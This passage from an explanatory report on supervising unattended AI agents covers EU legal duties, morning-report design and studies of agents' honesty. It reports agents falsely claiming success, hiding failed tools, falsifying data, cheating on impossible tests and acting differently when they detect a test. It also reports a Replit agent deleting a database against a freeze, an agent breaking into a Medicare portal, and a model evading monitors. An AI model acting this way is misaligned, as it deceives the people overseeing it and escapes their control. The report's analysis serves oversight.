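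The code also requires records of each person's daily hours of rest, with a copy for the seafarer. An owner who kept similar records would notice when one engineer was taking most of the calls. The Military Sealift Command split the night between two duty engineers, which at least gave each of them some hours without calls.

### What European law will require of a remote supervisor

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, directly covers one kind of unattended operation, the use of autonomous mobile machinery such as driverless pallet trucks. The rules for mobile machinery don't cover the store's fixed compressors.

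According to the text published by EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's online law library, such machines must, where relevant, have a "supervisory function". The regulation defines this as "remote non permanent surveillance", so the supervisor apparently doesn't have to watch all the time. The function must:

- give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning;
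- alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention;
- let the supervisor only stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position and a safe state;
- allow those commands only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.

The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. So an engineer with an ordinary phone by the bed would not be enough, because they also need to see the truck, perhaps through cameras.

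The regulation sets no time within which the supervisor must respond. Instead, the machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor is giving orders. The regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, is stricter about machinery that a person drives by remote control, which must stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time. The store also needs a fallback that starts when no human responds. Stopping is usually safe for a truck, but it is the wrong fallback for the store's cooling.

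More requirements are coming for machines that use AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says that an EU law in force since July 2026 moves the technical rules for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission still has to write these rules, which will cover human oversight among other subjects. The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), a Northern Ireland government paper, says they must apply from 2 August 2028. They will cover AI that performs a safety function or could endanger people or property if it fails, but only in types of machinery already subject to the regulation's stricter assessment routes. They won't cover AI that only improves performance, so they probably wouldn't apply to a controller that only tunes the store's cooling to save electricity. Its owner would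 still have to decide how quickly someone must answer the phone.

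## What must be reported, and can the AI's own account be believed?

When nobody watches the night shift, the owner learns what happened from the agent's report and the instrument records. In several tests from 2026, agents often reported unfinished work as finished, though OpenAI's newest model did far better than its predecessor in the company's own tests. An owner should therefore rely on the agent's account only where a separate record agrees with it. European law will require such records for some uses of AI, but probably not for a cold store.

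### Three reports for three readers

An overnight fault can lead to three reports. The agent reports to its supervisor (at the refrigerated store, the manager who arrives at 06:00). The employer may have to report to a regulator or to an injured party, such as a customer who ate spoiled fish. The agent's developer should tell its other customers about the fault, because the same model may be running their cold rooms.

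An employer may leave things out of a report for fear of a fine or a lawsuit, and a developer may do so for fear of losing sales. An agent has neither worry, but its training may have favoured reports that sound successful. The employer and the developer also rely on the agent's report to write their own. If the agent leaves out two hours without cooling and no instrument recorded them, the employer has nothing to tell a food inspector, and the developer never learns of the fault.

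### A morning report for the store

The example below covers one invented night. The last column shows whether the manager can confirm each entry from a record that the agent can't change.

| Part of the report | What the agent writes | Can a separate log confirm it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions taken | Defrosts at 23:10 and 03:20. Compressor 1 at reduced speed from 00:30 to 01:30. | Yes, from a power meter |
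| Limits approached | Room B reached 4.6°C at 01:58. The limit is 5°C. | Yes, from the separate thermometer |
| Alarms and calls | Door alarm in room A at 02:20, cleared at 02:31. No calls to the engineers. | Yes, from the alarm panel and phone records |
| Decisions deferred | Order for a new fan motor, held for the manager. | Yes, from the purchasing queue |
| Failed attempts | Fan 3 in room B did not restart at 01:41. It restarted at 01:52. The supplier's stock page did not load. | Fan: yes, from a power meter. Stock page: only if the network keeps a log |
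| Likely cause | Ice probably stopped fan 3, and room B warmed. | No, an engineer has to look |
| Not checked | Temperature of the goods beside the door in room A, where there is no sensor. | No, and a log can't show what else went unchecked |

The manager should compare the report and the logs in both directions. Checking each entry against a log will expose a reported event that never happened. To find an omission, the manager has to start from the log and look for events missing from the report, such as a forty-minute power cut. Ordinary software could do most of this before 06:00. It helps to set the headings and the list of alarms in advance, as the water plants must, and to require the word "none" where there is nothing to report.

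Entries about permission need particular care. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises the results of simulated hacking challenges that the UK AI Security Institute gave the company's newest flagship model. The model often tried to ask the user before it acted (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after only automated messages (27%). An agent like that could truthfully write "approval requested at 03:05" and leave the manager to assume that an engineer had agreed. In Project Vend, the shop agent wrote notes of a meeting that had never taken place. The report should name the person who answered the request for approval, and the phone record should show the call.

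*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report can misdescribe what the agent observed, or give a wrong technical explanation, even when the task succeeded. A cold room at the right temperature at 06:00 makes the stated cause easy to believe, but it doesn't show that the cause or the rest of the report is correct. If the report gives ice as the cause but the real fault is a worn motor, an engineer who trusts it will clear the ice and leave the motor unrepaired.

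### A deleted database

The best-known false report by an agent dates from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an agent from the company Replit that writes and runs software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes.

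When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted to running commands without permission. It also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He also wrote that the rollback did work.

The false statement made the damage sound worse than it was, so a supervisor can't assume that an agent's reporting errors will always make the agent look better. If Lemkin had believed the statement, he might have given up on data he could recover. A store manager who trusted a similar report might throw away good food.

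Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July and called it unacceptable. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem, according to NDTV. The claim about the rollback comes from Lemkin. Lemkin also complained that the agent had made up data, and Tom's Hardware reports that he found half-truths in an apology email it wrote at his request. The agent said it had panicked when its queries came back empty, which is another of its unverified statements.

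Masad's remedies included automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving rollback, and adding a planning-only mode. These changes would protect a customer whether or not the agent's reports were true. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knew to challenge what the agent said, but that only works when someone is awake to do it.

### How often agents misreport

One of OpenAI's tests is closely related to the "not checked" line of the morning report. The model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. Evaluators count how often the model's final message fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra failed to mention it in 1.6% of cases, compared with 77.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was between 2.5% and 3.3% when OpenAI gave it simulated time budgets ranging from four minutes to a year.

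If a cold room's thermometer link broke on ten nights a year and these rates carried over, Sol would hide the gap on about eight of those nights, and Astra would hide it about once in six years. The rates may not carry over, since a missing thermometer is a different problem from a missing search engine. They also depend on the version of the test. At launch, OpenAI reported about a tenfold difference between the two models, but the figures it published later that month work out to nearly fiftyfold.

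OpenAI also chose coding tasks that tend to provoke false reports, such as claims to have run a check that was never done. Sol misreported about four times as often as Astra. Both models ran without the standard instructions that OpenAI's own products include to discourage deception, so the company doesn't expect the same rates in ordinary use.

Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra falsified them in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim to a human or held back a correction. But across Apollo's test environments, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41–51% of samples, depending on the setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

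Tests by people outside OpenAI are less encouraging. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked agents to review sets of files in which the researchers had planted defects. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59–96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. The runs with false claims were also more likely to miss the planted defects.

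*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the actual state of the software they were working on. Among agents that explicitly state when they have finished, 75.8% of failures in one set of everyday app tasks came with a claim of success, though such false claims occurred in a much smaller share of all tasks. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% to 89% across models. Agents made false claims more often on easy tasks, which make up most of a quiet night at the store. On these tasks, they explored a little and then declared the job done.

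An agent's claims of success can also be nearly useless even when most of them are true. *CURA* (2026) ran two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The stronger agent solved 290 and the weaker 113.

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved | 80.3% | 31.3% |
| Claims of completion | 331 | 214 |
| Claims that were right | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Times it declared failure | 0 | 142 |

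A user would give any of the stronger agent's tasks about an 80% chance of success, both before and after the agent said it had finished. When the weaker agent said it had finished, the chance rose from 31% to 45%, though this still meant its claims were wrong more often than right. Its 142 admissions of failure also showed the user which tasks to check first.

*CURA* interprets this to mean that more capable agents do better work but lose their willingness to report trouble. Two models are too few to show a trend, and in the OpenAI results the more capable model reported more honestly. Honest reporting probably depends more on how a developer trained the model than on how capable it is. An owner should therefore repeat the test on the exact model the store will use, by disconnecting a sensor during the demonstration period and reading the next morning's report.

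Complaints from users suggest that the problem isn't confined to tests. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' accounts of failures by type, and 679 of them, or 10.3%, involved an agent misstating what it had done. In one, a user found that the agent hadn't updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. People who post about agents online are not a representative sample of users, and they can only complain about the false reports they discover.

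Models from other developers have improved on similar measures. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers prompts that call for a tool the model doesn't have. Mythos Preview avoided inventing a result 84.8% of the time, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often produced fake output, as if they had really queried a database. For a cold store, the equivalent would be a made-up temperature reading.

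### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second program can check this text for signs that the agent skipped a step or plans to hide a failure. For example, the agent might report "all rooms checked" even though it wrote in its reasoning that room C wasn't responding.

OpenAI measures how well this works by having a monitor answer questions about what a model did, then comparing the answers with the truth. The score, averaged over many tests, is

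score = share of bad behaviour caught × share of harmless behaviour left alone

so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only the actions. But Astra's reasoning was less revealing than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because it wrote less and left out the evidence the monitor needed. Sometimes it wrote almost nothing.

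Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow odd instructions while reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In passages of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. When told to think about something other than the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

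In other tests, OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage during a coding job and hide it. A sensitive monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions caught nearly every case. OpenAI's working monitor did less well at judging urgency. It pages the security team only for the highest-priority cases, and Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below that level. At the store, a serious alert rated too low would not wake the engineer and would wait in the queue until morning.

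OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI has also seen no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so a task that needs a lot of written reasoning should still leave traces. OpenAI released Astra because it committed fewer violations than Sol in other tests. But according to The Stack, Tomek Korbak, who works on this at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring the reasoning "has no good substitute now".

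The loss also limits what the honesty results can show. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models and had a monitor flag misconduct. Minor flags, which include overstating success, fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, and serious ones fell from 73 to 34. The monitor judged misconduct from the chain of thought, and Astra's contains less incriminating material, so some of the decrease could reflect misconduct that the monitor no longer detects. Tests that check the final message directly, such as the one with the broken search tool, don't have this weakness.

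Most owners couldn't use this method anyway, because developers often don't show customers the full reasoning. Even Apollo, whose business is evaluating models, had no access to Sol's. An owner who can get the full reasoning should treat it as one more clue, and should spend money on a thermometer first.

### Why a clean record is the wrong thing to reward

Suppose the owner scores the agent on its morning reports, and each problem it reports costs it c points. A hidden problem costs d points if someone discovers it, which happens with probability q. Hiding the problem then gives the better score on average whenever

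q × d < c

If nobody checks, q is zero and the AI always does better by hiding than by reporting. If the manager audits one night in ten, reporting is the better choice only when the penalty for hiding is more than ten times the penalty for reporting.

An agent can learn to leave problems out of its reports without working out that this helps it, and without anyone intending it, because training repeatedly strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A store that doesn't train its own model can produce a similar result by choosing the vendor whose trial reports listed the fewest problems.

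Having a language model grade the reports may make this worse. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that such judges treated a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished, whether or not it had. In one set of tasks, they also treated a longer, more complicated series of actions as a sign of success. Training an agent against such a judge would teach it to write confidently.

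Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems, which a model can pass only by cheating. According to *Section 4a*, from the same set of notes, the model cheated on 37.5% of them. An instruction not to cheat reduced this to 20.0%, which is still far too high for an unattended shift.

The formula suggests three remedies. A separate log raises q to nearly one for anything it measures. Random audits raise it for the rest, provided the agent can't predict them. If an agent leaves something out on 5% of nights and an engineer thoroughly checks 30 nights chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one omission is

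1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

The third remedy is to reduce c to zero for problems the agent reports promptly. This is hard because the owner still needs to demote an agent that keeps failing, and an agent trained to keep its authority would lose by confessing. The best solution is to base demotion on instrument readings wherever possible. If the thermometer would have revealed the warm room anyway, reporting it adds no penalty. The failure still counts against the agent's reliability, and hiding it counts separately and more heavily.

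The same caution applies to written reasoning. If a developer punishes a model for admitting bad intentions in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing them down. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, but it doesn't yet know why the model became so much better at controlling its reasoning.

### Eighty-three days to an email

People can be slow to report even when they know most of the facts. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. After trying and failing to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

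| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
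| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The breach went undetected for the first 54 days because nobody had looked at the right part of the independent record that existed. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of past agent runs, which it had started after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

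The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it spent them "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. The portal stayed open to the same attack all summer, but Services Australia confirmed the weakness and closed the portal within five days of the email.

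The email went to a public address for security tips, and Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called this unacceptable too. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours. A phone number for a standby operator would have worked better, and the store's contract with its vendor should include one for each side.

The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". In an internal briefing, the government rated the impact as low and saw no regulatory implications. That probably helps explain why nobody hurried, but OpenAI couldn't be sure how small the harm was until it had investigated, and the portal's owner was in a better position to judge.

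### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act has the most relevant reporting duties for employers that use AI, but they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The Act lists some of these by use, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity, or AI that recruits staff and evaluates their work. Others are products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. The Act calls the developer the provider and the organisation using the system the deployer. Three of its articles, as adopted in 2024, matter most for unattended work.

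Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, resist the tendency to over-trust it, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't require continuous monitoring, and the oversight measures can vary with the risk and the system's autonomy. But a system running overnight is still in use, so an arrangement in which nobody could intervene until morning would be hard to defend.

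Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. An employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

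Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report as soon as it has established a link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within these limits after learning of the incident:

- 15 days in general
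- 10 days for a death
- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure

The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, as OpenAI could have done in August. A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email. Article 73 probably wouldn't have covered the Medicare breach even in Europe, because an agent doing research isn't on the high-risk list and the harm was minor.

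These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 probably follows the same dates in practice, because it covers only high-risk systems and the high-risk classification doesn't apply until then. A European water company that lets an AI agent run safety equipment at night therefore has over a year before the Act requires it to keep logs.

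The refrigerated store has no such date to prepare for, because the list does not cover running the cooling in a food store. It also does not cover most offices, warehouses and shops, unless their AI manages staff or forms part of a regulated product. Food-safety law still requires the store to withdraw unsafe food, and accident law may require a report if someone is hurt. But those duties depend on the employer knowing that something went wrong, and a store without a separate thermometer may never find out. The owner can fill much of the gap by keeping the store's own logs for six months and requiring the vendor, by contract, to disclose known faults within 15 days.
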